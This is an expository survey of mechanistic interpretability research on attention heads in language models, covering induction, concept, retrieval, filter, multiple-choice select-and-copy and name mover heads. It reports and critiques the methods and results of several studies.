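### Learned pairs of tokens

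Apart from position, a head's query in the one-layer models of Elhage and colleagues depends only on the current token, and each key depends only on its source token. The QK circuit is then a table with one score for every pair of tokens in the vocabulary. Training raises the scores of pairs in which the source token often follows the current one, so a copying head predicts a likely next token that has already appeared in the text.

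The key token, the query token and the output token form a pattern that Elhage and colleagues call a skip-trigram. One skip-trigram links an earlier "lambda" to the LaTeX command for that letter. The output can also differ from the earlier token, as when an earlier "Israel" makes "nes" more likely after "K", as in "Knesset".

A table of pairs contains only what the model learned in training. Suppose a story has a character with the invented name "Zorv Quill". When "Zorv" comes up again, nothing learned in training would make a one-layer model attend to "Quill" rather than to any other word that could be a surname. In the story, "Quill" came right after "Zorv" the first time, but a head can use this clue only if the key at "Quill" contains information about the token before it.

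### Induction heads

In two-layer models, Elhage and colleagues found heads whose keys do contain this information, and named them induction heads. When a text has the form "A B … A", an induction head attends from the second A to B and raises B's logit.

The mechanism needs two heads in different layers. Take the text "cats eat fish . cats", which the model should continue with "eat". In the first layer, a previous-token head attends one place back from every position and copies what it finds into the residual stream:

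| Position | Token | Copied there by the previous-token head |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | cats | (nothing before it) |
| 2 | eat | cats |
| 3 | fish | eat |
| 4 | . | fish |
| 5 | cats | . |

In the second layer, the induction head computes its query from the "cats" at position 5. Its keys depend on the copied tokens in the last column, so the query matches the key at position 2. The head's OV circuit reads the token there and raises the logit of "eat".

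With $W_V'$ and $W_O'$ as the value and output matrices of the previous-token head, the part of the induction head's score that matters is

$$s_j \approx \frac{x_i^\top\, W_Q^\top W_K\, W_O' W_V'\, x_{j-1}}{\sqrt{d}}$$

The score for position $j$ depends on the token at position $j-1$. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, because the output of one head contributes to the keys of another.

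An induction head selects by content, but it depends on a head that selects by position, so some rearrangements of the text can make the induction head look positional. If we move "cats eat" as a unit, the induction head's attention follows it. If we swap only "eat" and "fish", the attention stays at position 2, because the token there still comes after "cats" and its key therefore still matches the query. Exchanging the keys themselves would show that the head selects by content, since the attention would follow the key that contains "cats".

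When the current token has not appeared before, the induction heads in these models attend to an attention sink, a marker at the start of the text, and contribute almost nothing.

Elhage and colleagues tested the explanation on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. Token pairs learned in training don't help predict such a text, because its tokens are in an order the model has never seen. The induction heads still attended to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence.

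The weights were consistent with this behaviour. The OV circuits of the induction heads had mostly positive eigenvalues, as copying requires, and so did the matrix in the equation above, which indicates that tokens tend to match themselves. There is a risk of circularity, because the researchers first noticed these heads by their strong connection to the previous-token head. But a strong connection could also have had negative eigenvalues, in which case tokens would tend to avoid matching themselves.

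Elhage and colleagues later found a bug in their software and corrected their measurements of which heads connect to which. The corrected results still showed the link to the previous-token head, but they also showed that two of the induction heads read from a head that attends to the last several tokens. Matching more than one preceding token would help when the current token is common. For example, "the" may occur dozens of times in a text, while "under the" occurs much less often.

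### Induction heads in larger models

Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, looked for induction heads in models from several families. The largest was OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion parameters, of which it uses about 1 billion for each token. Each test text was 256 tokens long, contained a random pair "A B", and ended with a second A. Xu selected the heads that attended to B at least 50 times as much as to an average position, then set their output to zero. As a control, Xu removed the same number of other heads from the same layers.

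In every model, predicting B required three to six heads. In Pythia-1B, a previous-token head is in layer 3 and one of the induction heads is in layer 4, the order the mechanism requires. Three heads in this model passed the threshold and accounted for 94% of the effect. Xu thinks the rest came from heads that sometimes perform induction and sometimes attend to the first token.

The behaviour these heads support was weak in this test, though. Before any ablation, accuracy was 4.05% in Pythia-1B, 1.00% in OLMo 1B and 4.80% in OLMoE, still far above the chance rate of about 0.01% for tokens drawn from nearly 10,000. A single earlier pair may be weak evidence that a repeat is coming, whereas a long repeated passage is strong evidence.

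Induction appears early in training. In the three models with about 1 billion active parameters, the previous-token and induction heads that Xu tracked had formed by 0.3% to 2.1% of the way through training.

### From shared words to shared meaning

By the middle layers, the vector at a token's position contains information about the token's meaning and context, so a head there can match more than identical tokens. *Understanding Matching Mechanisms in Cross-Encoders* (Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues, 2025) studied this in MonoBERT, a model that reads a search query and a document together and rates the document's relevance. The study compared the attention between query and document for relevant documents and for randomly chosen ones. The differences suggest that heads in the early to middle layers match words that the query and document share, while heads from the middle layers on match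 words with related meanings.

They also propose a formula for how such heads compute their scores. Suppose each vector is the sum of a part common to all tokens in the search query ($c_Q$) or in the document ($c_D$), a part for the token's own meaning ($m$), and a remainder that has little effect. With $A$ as the head's QK matrix, the score is then approximately

$$c_Q^\top A\, c_D + m_i^\top A\, m_j$$

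The first term directs attention from the search query to the document instead of back to the query. The second is large when the two tokens have similar meanings. Most of the heads that Vast and colleagues had selected by the heads' attention fit this description. Their measure of whether $A$ matches a meaning with itself equals the sum of $A$'s eigenvalues, so it is closely related to the measure used for induction heads.

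The evidence that the model needs these matches is weaker. Blocking attention between the search query and the document lowered the model's ranking score from 0.81 to 0.80 in one direction and to 0.79 in the other. Neither change was statistically significant. The information may have reached the final rating by another route, such as through the special tokens that separate the two texts.

### Heads that copy whole words

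An ordinary induction head copies one token at a time. This is not enough for translation, because a word and its equivalent can have different numbers of tokens. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) searched four models with roughly 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama-2, Llama-3, OLMo-2 and Pythia) for heads that copy a whole word at once.

Their prompts contained a string of random tokens, then a word or name of several tokens, then the same random string again. "Waxwing", for example, splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". At the end of the second string, the next token should be "w". They took each head's output at this point, inserted it into a prompt with a different first half, and measured how much this raised the probability of "ax" after "w". A head that copies only the next token would have little effect on "ax". When they replaced the word with random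 tokens, the largest effects were at least three times smaller, so the heads were not simply copying any two tokens in a row.

Heads that scored high on this test, which the researchers call concept induction heads, were mostly different from the token heads, which copied single random tokens. Before copying a word, token heads tended to attend to its first token and concept heads to its last. For "windowpane", which splits into "window", "p" and "ane", the token heads attended to "window" and the concept heads to "ane". Earlier research had found that models often store the meaning of a word at its last token. The separation is not complete, since one of the strongest token heads in Llama-2 also attended to the ends of words.

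To find out what each group is needed for, Feucht and colleagues gave the models a list of ten words followed by the beginning of a second list, which repeated, translated or otherwise changed the first. Then they replaced the output of one group of heads with its average:

| Task | Without concept heads | Without token heads |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Accuracy falls | Little change |
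| Copying random tokens | Little change | Accuracy falls |
| Copying English words | Little change | Little change |

These results are for Llama-2; Llama-3 and OLMo-2 behaved similarly, but removing the token heads had less clear effects in Pythia. Removing either group of heads did not stop English words from being copied, because the other group can copy them too. When Llama-2 had to copy a sentence without its 32 strongest token heads, it produced a paraphrase, with some phrases missing and others in a new order. Llama-3 rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression.

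Concept heads seem to copy meaning that isn't tied to any one language. Researchers took the outputs of these heads while Llama-2 translated "child" from Spanish to Italian, then inserted them into a prompt that translated another word from Japanese to Chinese. The model wrote the Chinese word for "child". The effect was strongest when they used about 80 heads. Inserting the outputs of a different group, called function vector heads, changed the language of the answer but not the word being translated.

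These experiments show more about what concept heads copy than about how they find it. The random tokens before the word are the same both times, so a head could find the word through a literal match. The key at the word's last token would then have to include information about a token several places back, which an ordinary previous-token head can't supply on its own. In the translation task, a head could match the meaning of the word just translated, or it could use the word's position in the list. Patching the heads' outputs can't distinguish these explanations, because the output is the same however the head chose its source.

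Most concept heads were in the early and middle layers, while the token heads were more scattered and more often in late layers. Vast and colleagues found almost the reverse order in MonoBERT, so a head's depth is a poor guide to whether it matches spelling or meaning.

### Retrieval heads in long texts

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, studied heads that copy an answer out of a long document. They used the needle-in-a-haystack test, in which the model answers a question about a sentence hidden in unrelated text. One hidden sentence recommends that people in San Francisco "eat a sandwich in Dolores Park". A head counts as copying a token if, when the model generates that token, the head's largest attention weight falls on the same token in the hidden sentence. The head's retrieval score is the share of the hidden sentence's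 tokens that it copies.

The researchers tested models from the Llama 2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen families, running about 600 tests per model on texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens. Only 3% to 6% of heads scored above 0.1, and roughly half or more scored zero. When the researchers disabled the 50 highest-scoring heads, about 5% of the total, every model's result on the test fell below 50 out of 100. Results fell much less when they disabled random heads. The effect on questions about news articles was smaller. F1, a standard measure of answer quality, fell by 9.2% in one comparison and 23.1% in another.

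When a model invented an answer, its retrieval heads had mostly attended to the first token of the text, as we would expect if heads attend to an attention sink when they find no match. Heads that had high scores before a model received extra training on long texts also had high scores afterward, with a correlation above 0.8. Wu and colleagues conclude that ordinary pretraining had already produced these heads. They also report correlations below 0.1 between model families, but we can learn little from this, because there is no reason for head 5 in one family to correspond to head 5 in another.

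The retrieval score doesn't show what the query matches. Suppose the model has just generated "eat" from the sentence about San Francisco. An induction head would attend to the token after the earlier "eat", which is "a", and the model would generate "a" next. By repeating this step, the head could score on every token except the first without using the meaning of the question. Wu and colleagues' score therefore can't distinguish retrieval heads from induction heads, though they regard the two as different. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) uses the same definition of a retrieved token. A stricter test would count only the first token of each answer and use questions that share no words with the hidden sentence.

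### Filter heads

The clearest evidence for matching by meaning comes from Sen Sharma and colleagues, who patched the queries of the 79 filter heads in Llama-3.3-70B from one list prompt into another. In these heads, the query encodes a condition, such as "is a fruit", and the keys encode enough about each item to determine whether it meets the condition.

The researchers found these heads with an optimisation procedure that switched the patch on or off for each head. It looked for a small set whose patched queries made the model prefer the item that met the transferred condition. The set makes up less than 2% of the model's heads, mostly in the middle layers. The heads' combined attention does fall on the item that meets the condition. This independently supports the explanation, because the procedure ignored where the heads attended.

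The search used only lists of objects. The same heads also worked for some other conditions:

| Condition | Llama-3.3-70B | Gemma-2-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Type of object | 86.3% | 82.4% |
| Person's profession | 83.6% | 77.0% |
| Person's nationality | 50.4% | 30.5% |
| Country of a landmark | 57.6% | 41.0% |
| Rhymes with a given word | 4.1% | 1.8% |

Each figure is the share of prompts on which the patched model chose the item that fitted the transferred condition, counting only prompts that it answered correctly without the patch. A low figure therefore doesn't mean that the model can't do the task. Without the patch, Llama answered 99% of the nationality questions correctly.

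Some of the failures may occur because the keys lack the necessary information. Nationality is less closely tied to a person's name than "fruit" is to "peach", and the model may not have recalled it by the time the filter heads compute their keys. Sen Sharma and colleagues tested this by starting the prompt with an instruction to recall each person's nationality. Success in Llama rose to 62.5%, and a similar instruction for landmarks raised it to 67.0%. The failure on rhymes seems to have a different cause. The heads also didn't show their usual attention pattern on tasks that involved counting letters or alphabetical order, which suggests that they compare the meanings of words and not their forms.

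The conditions transferred well between languages. In Gemma-2-27B, success ranged from 76.0% to 85.2% across every combination of English, Spanish, French, Hindi and Thai. Placing the items on one line or in a bulleted list made little difference. Longer lists also had little effect in Llama, where the patch still worked about 80% of the time with seven wrong items. Smaller models have such heads too. For types of objects, the patch succeeded in 82.6% of cases in Llama-3.1-8B and 85.6% in Gemma-2-9B.

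Adding the queries for "fruit" and "vehicle" produced a query for "fruit or vehicle". It selected the right item in 334 of 512 cases (65%), from lists in which only one item met either condition. The arithmetic of the dot product explains why addition works as "or":

$$(q_1 + q_2) \cdot k = q_1 \cdot k + q_2 \cdot k$$

A key gets a high score if it matches one query strongly, provided that the other query doesn't cancel the match.

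Filter heads and concept induction heads are mostly different heads. Sen Sharma and colleagues used Feucht and colleagues' method to find the 79 strongest concept induction heads in Llama-3.3-70B. Only one was also a filter head, and patching all 79 together succeeded in 8.0% of cases. Patching token induction heads never succeeded.

The filter heads also matter for some list tasks much more than for others. The researchers repeated the search for each task and then blocked the heads it found:

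| Task | Accuracy without filter heads | Accuracy without random heads |
|---|---|---|
| Name the first item of a kind | 13.1% | 97.3% |
| Name the last item of a kind | 9.2% | 99.4% |
| Count the items of a kind | 89.8% | 99.2% |
| Say whether there is an item of a kind | 98.6% | 99.2% |

The model mostly counts items and checks for their presence without these heads. The first two tasks do need the heads, but conditions taken from those tasks transferred poorly to others. To find the first building in a list, a head has to use both content and position, so its query may combine "building" with "first" in a way that doesn't work in a prompt that asks for something else.

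It is also unclear what the filter heads pass on. When Sen Sharma and colleagues patched the heads' outputs instead of their queries, the model became more likely to name both the item the heads had selected and whatever was now in that item's old position.

### Flagging the items in advance

When the question comes before the list, Llama mostly stores a flag in the matching item's vector while processing the list and looks up the flag at the end, so patching the queries of filter heads changes little. The order matters because the causal mask prevents the vectors at "peach" and "bus" from depending on a question that comes after them, so in that case the model can compare the items with the question only at the end.

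Sen Sharma and colleagues tested for these flags by replacing the vectors at each item with vectors for the same word in a neutral text, which keep the word's meaning but contain no information about the question. Accuracy fell to 46.1% when the question came before the items, but was still 96.1% when it came after them, so the replacement itself did little harm.

In a second experiment, the researchers planted a false flag. Suppose a prompt asks for the vehicle and then lists a fruit, a vehicle and a musical instrument. The researchers replaced the vectors at the instrument with those from a run that had asked for an instrument. For every other item, they used vectors from a run in which that item was not the answer, so only the instrument had a flag. They also replaced the vectors at the end of the prompt, in one layer at a time, with those from a run that asked for the fruit. When they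 did this in an early layer, the model chose the instrument rather than the vehicle or the fruit. When the question came at the end of the prompt instead, planting a flag made almost no difference.

The two strategies can operate together. Without flags, Llama still got 46.1% of the answers right, far more than it would by guessing from a list of five or six items. Transferring queries from prompts with the question first to prompts with the question last also worked in 39.8% of cases. In Gemma-2-27B, the opposite transfer worked in 41.2% of cases, so a strong query for a condition can sometimes override the flags.

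Both strategies select by content, because the flag is part of the item's vector and would move with it. They differ in where the model compares the item with the question. When a head looks up a flag, earlier components have already matched "fruit" with "peach".

### How attention to content develops

Xu trained a 51-million-parameter model on simple children's stories to study how such selection emerges. Some of the training texts contained a secret code, followed by other material and then a request for the code. The code was always one of 512 single-token words. Xu trained the model six times from different random starting points. All six versions learned the task, but each used different heads.

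Xu tracked the heads by how much their outputs varied from one prompt to another. For each head, Xu collected the outputs at the point where the model has to answer and computed the singular values $\sigma_k$ of the resulting matrix, which describe how much the outputs vary in each direction. The participation ratio is

$$\text{PR} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k^2}{\sum_l \sigma_l^2}$$

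The ratio is 1 if all the outputs point in the same direction, and 10 if they are spread evenly over ten directions. A head that always attends to a default position, such as a marker at the start, writes the same vector every time, so its ratio is about 1. If the head switches to copying the codeword, its output depends on which codeword the text contains, and the ratio rises.

In one of the six versions, four of the 16 heads in the first layer stood out around training step 800, just as the model began to answer correctly. These four heads attended to the codeword much more than to other positions. At step 4,000, removing them reduced accuracy from about 96% to about 20%. Removing either four other heads from the same layer or ten heads from later layers had no effect.

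The timing fits a change from default attention to attention that follows the codeword, but the participation ratio doesn't measure where a head attends. It can also be high for a head that selects nothing. In the Pythia models, Xu found ratios around 60 in the first layer before training, when the heads spread their attention at random over many different tokens.

Because the four heads are in the first layer, they read only token embeddings and positions, so their keys at the codeword can't include the preceding words "The secret code is". The heads must therefore recognise the codeword as one of the 512 words, unless they can identify it by its position. Recognising it as a known word would make them closer to the learned pairs of a one-layer model than to an induction head, and they would probably fail on a codeword from outside the set.

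## Heads that pick the answer in multiple-choice questions

Suppose a multiple-choice question asks which singer appeared in the film "A League of Their Own", and the options are "A. Brandy", "B. Madonna", "C. Garth Brooks" and "D. Whitney Houston". A language model has to pick the right option and then output its letter. Tulchinskii and colleagues looked for single heads that pick the option, and named them select-and-copy heads. In many LLaMA models, the best head picked the right option more often than the model itself gave the right letter.

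### The QK-score

Tulchinskii and colleagues read a head's choice from its query at the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to answer, and its keys at the line breaks that end the options. If $N$ is the last position and $t_m$ is the position of the line break after option $m$, the QK-score of that option is

$$S_m = q_N \cdot k_{t_m}$$

The option with the highest QK-score counts as the head's answer.

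A line break has no meaning of its own, but earlier heads can collect an option's meaning there because it comes after the whole option. If option B is "Madonna", the letter "B" can't contain any information about her because it comes before her name. In LLaMA-2-7B, the line break and the full stop just before it worked best, while averaging over all the tokens of an option worked poorly.

The query and keys are taken before the RoPE rotation. When the model runs, a head's score also depends on how far back each line break is. In the film question, the line break after A is 20 tokens further back than the one after D. Leaving out the rotation removes the direct effect of this distance on the score, although the vectors can still contain position information from earlier layers.

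The QK-score is also computed only at these line breaks. A head could put 99% of its attention weight on an attention sink and still have its highest QK-score at the right option, while copying almost nothing from that option. So we also need the attention weights to know whether a head selects an option. For L14H24 in LLaMA-2-7B, the attention weights agree with the QK-score. In the film question, the head's weight is concentrated on the line breaks, with the most on the one after "Madonna".

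In a model's first layer, the QK-score is the same for every option, because every line break has the same embedding and therefore, without RoPE, the same key. This probably explains why, in the revised version of the study, all 28 first-layer heads of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B chose option A whatever the right answer was. Tulchinskii and colleagues interpret this as a preference for the first position, but a program that resolves ties in favour of the first option would produce the same result.

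### Choosing and testing heads

The main experiments used four datasets of about 10,000 questions each. MMLU has exam questions on many subjects, and CosmosQA tests reading comprehension and common sense. The task in HellaSwag is to choose the best ending to a short text, and in HaluDialogue it is to choose the best reply in a conversation. For each dataset, Tulchinskii and colleagues used 5% of the questions to find the head that was right most often, then measured its accuracy on the rest.

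The questions used to test a head must be separate from those used to select it, because LLaMA-2-7B has 1,024 heads. If they all guessed at random among four options, the most accurate would be right on about 31% of 500 questions, but only about 25% of new ones.

Tulchinskii and colleagues also added two options that are never right, "I don't know" and "None of the above". These help to separate heads that have an accuracy of 25% for different reasons. With the added options, accuracy drops to almost zero for a head that always picks the last option and to 16.7% for a head that picks at random. It usually stays at about 25% for a head that matches options to the question but does it badly.

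The extra options make the comparison with the model less fair, though. The model is wrong whenever it outputs E or F, whereas the researchers choose the head using labelled questions, which favours heads that ignore E and F. They acknowledge that the extra options are a main reason their models score lower than the developers reported.

To test whether a choice depends on the order of the options, they shuffled the texts of options A to D and asked each question again. Permutation accuracy is the share of the $n$ questions answered correctly both times:

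$$\text{PA} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} I_i\, I_i'$$

Here $I_i$ is 1 if the first answer to question $i$ is right and 0 otherwise, and $I_i'$ is the same for the shuffled version. A model that always answers "A" has an accuracy of 25% but a permutation accuracy of about 6%. If a head chose purely by content, its accuracy and permutation accuracy would be equal. However, the researchers selected the best head again after shuffling, so the two answers to a question may come from different heads.

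### Where the gains occur

These results are for base models without any example questions in the prompt. Permutation accuracy is in brackets.

| Model and dataset | Model's own answer | QK-score of the chosen head |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B, HaluDialogue | 21.1% (5.4%) | 37.1% (17.7%) |
| LLaMA-2-13B, CosmosQA | 29.6% (19.4%) | 58.2% (44.3%) |
| LLaMA-3-8B, HellaSwag | 33.5% (15.8%) | 60.9% (50.8%) |
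| LLaMA-3-8B, MMLU | 60.3% (50.4%) | 61.0% (51.5%) |
| LLaMA-3-70B, CosmosQA | 82.0% (75.7%) | 87.6% (81.7%) |
| LLaMA-3-70B, MMLU | 75.3% (68.8%) | 74.5% (66.0%) |

The revised version reports a larger gain for LLaMA-3.1-70B on HaluDialogue, from 18.9% to 68.7%. Always answering "A" would score 25%, so the model probably chose E or F much of the time when it scored 18.9%.

Across ten LLaMA models of 8 to 70 billion parameters and the four datasets, the gain averages 12.3 percentage points where the model's own accuracy is below 50%, and 3.2 points elsewhere. Some of this difference is inevitable, because a low score leaves more room for improvement. But the gain also shrinks when the model gets help with the format. On MMLU with no examples in the prompt, LLaMA-2-7B scored 26.7% and the head 33.6%. With five examples, the model scored 43.8% and the head 42.7%. After fine-tuning on each dataset,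 the model with no examples did slightly better than the head on three of the four datasets.

This supports the claim that a model can have the information it needs and still fail to output the right letter. When a model fine-tuned on HaluDialogue was given one example in the prompt, its accuracy fell from 92.3% to 47.4%, but the QK-score fell only from 90.5% to 85.8%.

Simpler methods can recover such information. PriDe estimates how strongly the model favours each letter and corrects for it. It did badly for LLaMA-2-7B without examples, partly because of options E and F, but for LLaMA-3.1-8B it recovered most of the QK-score's gain on HellaSwag. Cloze prompting compares the probabilities of the answers' texts instead of their letters. With four options and no examples, it beat the QK-score by 14 points on HellaSwag (52% against 38%) and by 2 to 3 points on the other three datasets.

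Tulchinskii and colleagues also suggest that models often select the right option in the middle layers and lose it later. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the chosen head selected the right option on 47.7% of the CosmosQA questions that the model got wrong, but on only 24.3% of such questions in MMLU. Guessing among the four real options would give 25%, so the MMLU result is weak evidence. Their layer-by-layer analysis also points to a different explanation. Most heads in the later layers end up selecting the right option when the model answers correctly, but their selections stay divided among the options when it answers wrongly.

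### Words, meanings and places

Tulchinskii and colleagues tested the format without requiring any knowledge by writing questions such as "Which of the following options corresponds to 'optimal'?", where one option is "optimal" and the others are random words. LLaMA-2-7B did poorly, but its best head had an accuracy of 99.5%. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, at least 30 heads had accuracies of at least 98.5%.

However, a head can solve this task by matching identical words, because the question's word also appears among the options. The abstract of the revised version mentions a test without this overlap, but every synthetic task in the paper and its appendices has it, including the versions with up to 24 options, with unusual labels, and in Italian, French and Russian. Asking for a synonym or a translation would have removed the overlap. Two of LLaMA-2-7B's five best heads on this task, L8H8 and L12H15,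 were not among its best on the real datasets, so they may only match words.

The real datasets are better evidence for matching by meaning, but their options may give away the answer even without the question. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, found that language models can reach high accuracy from the options alone. Some options may look more plausible, or one may stand out from the others, like a single even number among odd ones. A head that preferred such options would also appear to match them to the question. Removing the question and recalculating the QK-score would show how much of a head's accuracy comes from this, but Tulchinskii and colleagues don't report such a test.

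They also report a second score, the head's ordinary attention weight on each line break, which includes RoPE. Since the softmax doesn't change which option scores highest, only RoPE can make a head's choice differ between the two scores. For LLaMA-2-7B, they compared the scores on four datasets, with zero to five examples in the prompt. The QK-score did better in 14 of the 24 cases and the attention weight in 9, with one tie. On average, the QK-score was ahead by only 0.3 percentage points.

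So it isn't necessary to remove RoPE to find heads that pick the right option. The comparison doesn't show how much RoPE affects any particular head, because the researchers chose the best head separately for each score.

Removing RoPE also doesn't make the choice independent of position. The next table gives accuracy on MMLU for LLaMA-2-7B and its two most stable heads, without examples, according to which option was right:

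| | A is right | B is right | C is right | D is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own answer | 73.4% | 7.9% | 0.6% | 28.3% |
| QK-score of L14H20 | 43.9% | 9.0% | 10.8% | 60.2% |
| QK-score of L14H24 | 30.7% | 58.5% | 33.2% | 14.4% |

The model mostly answers "A", L14H20 favours the first and last options, and L14H24 favours B. With five examples in the prompt, L14H24 was right on about half the questions whose answer was B, C or D, but on only 14.3% of those whose answer was A. A head that selected purely by meaning would do about equally well regardless of the right answer's position. Because the QK-score contains no rotation, these preferences must come from the query and key vectors. One possible reason is that the line break after D can contain information about all four options, while the one after A can only contain information about the first.

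### Stable heads and ablation

The same heads often did well on several datasets. In LLaMA-2-7B, the four most stable heads were all in layer 14 (heads 13, 20, 24 and 26). In LLaMA-3.1-8B, layer 17's head 24 (L17H24) was in the top 1% on all four datasets, whatever the number of examples. L16H19 was in the top 1% on three datasets, and L16H26, L17H29 and L14H5 were each in the top 1% on two.

Tulchinskii and colleagues could also find stable heads without knowing the right answers. They multiplied a head's average attention to the line breaks by how often it chose an option other than its most frequent choice. The product is low for a head that gives the options little attention and for one that always picks the same option. All four stable heads of LLaMA-2-7B were in the top 20 by this measure, which suggests that they attend to the options and that their high accuracy isn't just a result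 of the labelled questions used to select them.

To test whether the models need such heads, the researchers zeroed the outputs of ten of them in LLaMA-2-7B and LLaMA-3-8B. On most datasets, accuracy fell to around chance and sometimes below it. Removing ten random heads from the middle layers lowered accuracy less. A fall below chance is ambiguous, because a model that had lost only the ability to find the right option would still get some answers right by guessing. The ablated models may also have become more likely to choose E or F.

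The results were less clear in two models with further training, LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Removing the select-and-copy heads still hurt performance a lot, but in some cases removing the same number of random heads hurt it about as much. Tulchinskii and colleagues suggest that other heads contribute to the answer in such models.

### Correct-letter heads in Chinchilla

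None of these experiments measures what the heads copy. The QK-score doesn't use the value vectors, and ablation shows that a head's output matters but not what it contains. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025), a study of questions about images, has the same limitation. It identifies four "copy" heads in the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL by how much more attention they give to one option than to the others, which measures only selection. The heads' attention varied with the set of labels.

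Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind, provides more direct evidence for copying. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, multiplied the output of every head and feed-forward network by the unembedding matrix to measure how much each raised the right letter's logit above the average for the four letters. Forty-five components, including 32 heads, accounted for 80% of the total positive effect. Replacing the outputs of all 45 on one question with their outputs from a second question made the model give the second question's answer most of the time.

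Some of these are correct-letter heads, which copy the letter of the right option by attending to it from the last token and raising its logit. Because each letter comes before its option, the letter alone can't indicate whether the option is right, so the information about which letter to attend to must come from elsewhere.

Lieberum and colleagues traced this information to another group, the content gatherers. The most prominent, L24H18, attends from the last token to the text of the right answer, and its output affects the queries of the correct-letter heads in later layers. (A letter can contain information about the options before it, so some heads may partly work out the answer from the letters.)

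The heads that Tulchinskii and colleagues found resemble the content gatherers more than the correct-letter heads, because, like the content gatherers, they attend to the end of an option. If they work in the same way, they copy information about the chosen option, and later heads turn it into a letter. Replacing the value vector at the line break that ends the chosen option would test this.

To find out how the correct-letter heads select the right letter, Lieberum and colleagues subtracted the average query and key and kept only the three directions in which the vectors varied most. Attention computed from these three directions worked as well as attention computed from the full vectors. The keys formed four clusters, one for each letter, and the queries pointed towards the cluster for the correct letter. Three directions are enough to separate any four points after subtracting their average,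 so this result doesn't show whether the clusters represent the letters themselves or their places in the list.

The researchers guessed that they represent places, so that the query asks for "the second item" and the key at B identifies it as such. They tested this by changing the prompts:

| Change to the prompt | Effect on the three-direction version |
|---|---|
| Different punctuation between options | Little change |
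| No introductory sentence | Little change |
| Random capital letters as labels | Recovers one third to half of the loss |
| Numbers as labels | Heads don't seem to contribute |

The result suggests that the heads use both a label's place in the list and its identity as one of the letters A to D, since random letters worked, but less well than A to D. When the labels were numbers, Chinchilla itself did badly, and its correct-letter heads gave the labels almost no attention. The value vectors seemed intact, so the heads probably failed at selection.

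Absolute position in the text is an unlikely explanation, because the patches worked even though the questions had different lengths. Lieberum and colleagues also found that largely the same heads were involved in a synthetic task, but this task has the same weakness as the later one for LLaMA. It asks which option corresponds to a given word that is itself one of the options.

### A single head in Olmo

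In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) studied how smaller models connect the right answer to its label. Their simplest task gives the answer in the prompt ("Corn is yellow. What color is corn?") and lists "yellow" among four colours. All the models could answer correctly without options, so any failure with options must come from the multiple-choice format. The base version of Olmo 7B went from near chance to almost perfect on this task between training steps 80,000 and 100,000.

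The researchers then used activation patching at the last token in the instruction-tuned version of Olmo, on pairs of prompts that listed the same options in different orders. Patching the output of layer 24 was enough to switch the answer to the other prompt's letter, and a single head in that layer caused this. The answer letter's logit rose mainly in later layers, where between one and four of the 32 heads in each layer noticeably raised the logit of any letter. Feed-forward networks raised the logits of all four letters by about the same amount.

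When the options were labeled Q, Z, R and X, Olmo first gave some probability to A, B, C and D, which weren't in the prompt, and switched to the right labels only at layer 29. Qwen 2.5 1.5B did the same, switching at layer 23.

In another experiment, the right answer stayed in the same place but the labels changed from letters to numbers. Layer 29, not layer 24, determined which symbol the model gave. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that layer 24 may encode the right option's place in the list, and layer 29 its label. These patches replaced outputs, so they don't show where the head in layer 24 attends. But if the suggestion is right, the head passes on the answer's place in the list rather than its text or letter.

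## When the matched content is itself a position

Suppose a text lists "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie", and an earlier layer has marked the vector at "jam" as the second food. A later head whose query contains the code "second food" will match the key at "jam". If an experimenter swaps the keys of "jam" and "pie", the head attends to "pie", which now has the marked key, so the head passes the test for selection by content. But the model originally picked "jam" only because of its place in the list and would have picked any other food there.

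The mark on "jam" could contain its token position (7, if the comma counts as a token), its order in the list (second), or something specific to "jam", which would let a matching query point to that item wherever it appears. Adding a sentence before the list changes only the token position. Swapping Joe's clause with Pete's changes both the token position and the order, but a pointer to "jam" still leads to "jam".

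### Name mover heads

To complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small uses heads that select partly by the order of the names. The model gives "Mary" a higher logit than "John" in 99.3% of such sentences, with an average difference of 3.56. Three late heads, called name mover heads, copy the name and give "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.59. Both names are in the text, so something has to direct these heads away from "John".

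Wang and colleagues traced this steering through a circuit of 26 heads, which achieves 87% of the full model's logit difference when they replace the output of all other heads with averages. It works in three steps:

1. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first "John", and induction heads attend to the token after it.
2. At the end of the sentence, four S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, "John") attend to the second "John" and copy what the earlier heads wrote there.
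3. The output of the S-inhibition heads enters the queries of the name mover heads and lowers their attention to the first "John", which leaves "Mary" as the name to copy.

The S-inhibition heads could be passing on the name to avoid (a token signal), the place to avoid (a position signal), or both. To separate the signals, Wang and colleagues took the heads' outputs from other sentences and inserted them into the original one. The names Alice and Bob stand for random names here:

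| Sentence that supplied the outputs | Name to avoid | Place to avoid | Lead of "Mary" over "John" in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John … John | John | Second name | 3.55 |
| Alice and Bob … Bob | Unrelated | Second name | 2.45 |
| John and Mary … Mary | Mary | Second name | 1.77 |
| John and Mary … John | John | First name | −0.99 |
| Alice and Bob … Alice | Unrelated | First name | −1.96 |
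| Mary and John … Mary | Mary | First name | −3.16 |

The place to avoid determines which name wins in every row. In the third row, the token signal says to avoid "Mary", but the model still prefers "Mary" because the position signal points to the second name. Wang and colleagues summarise the results as

$$\text{lead} \approx 2.31\,p + 0.99\,t$$

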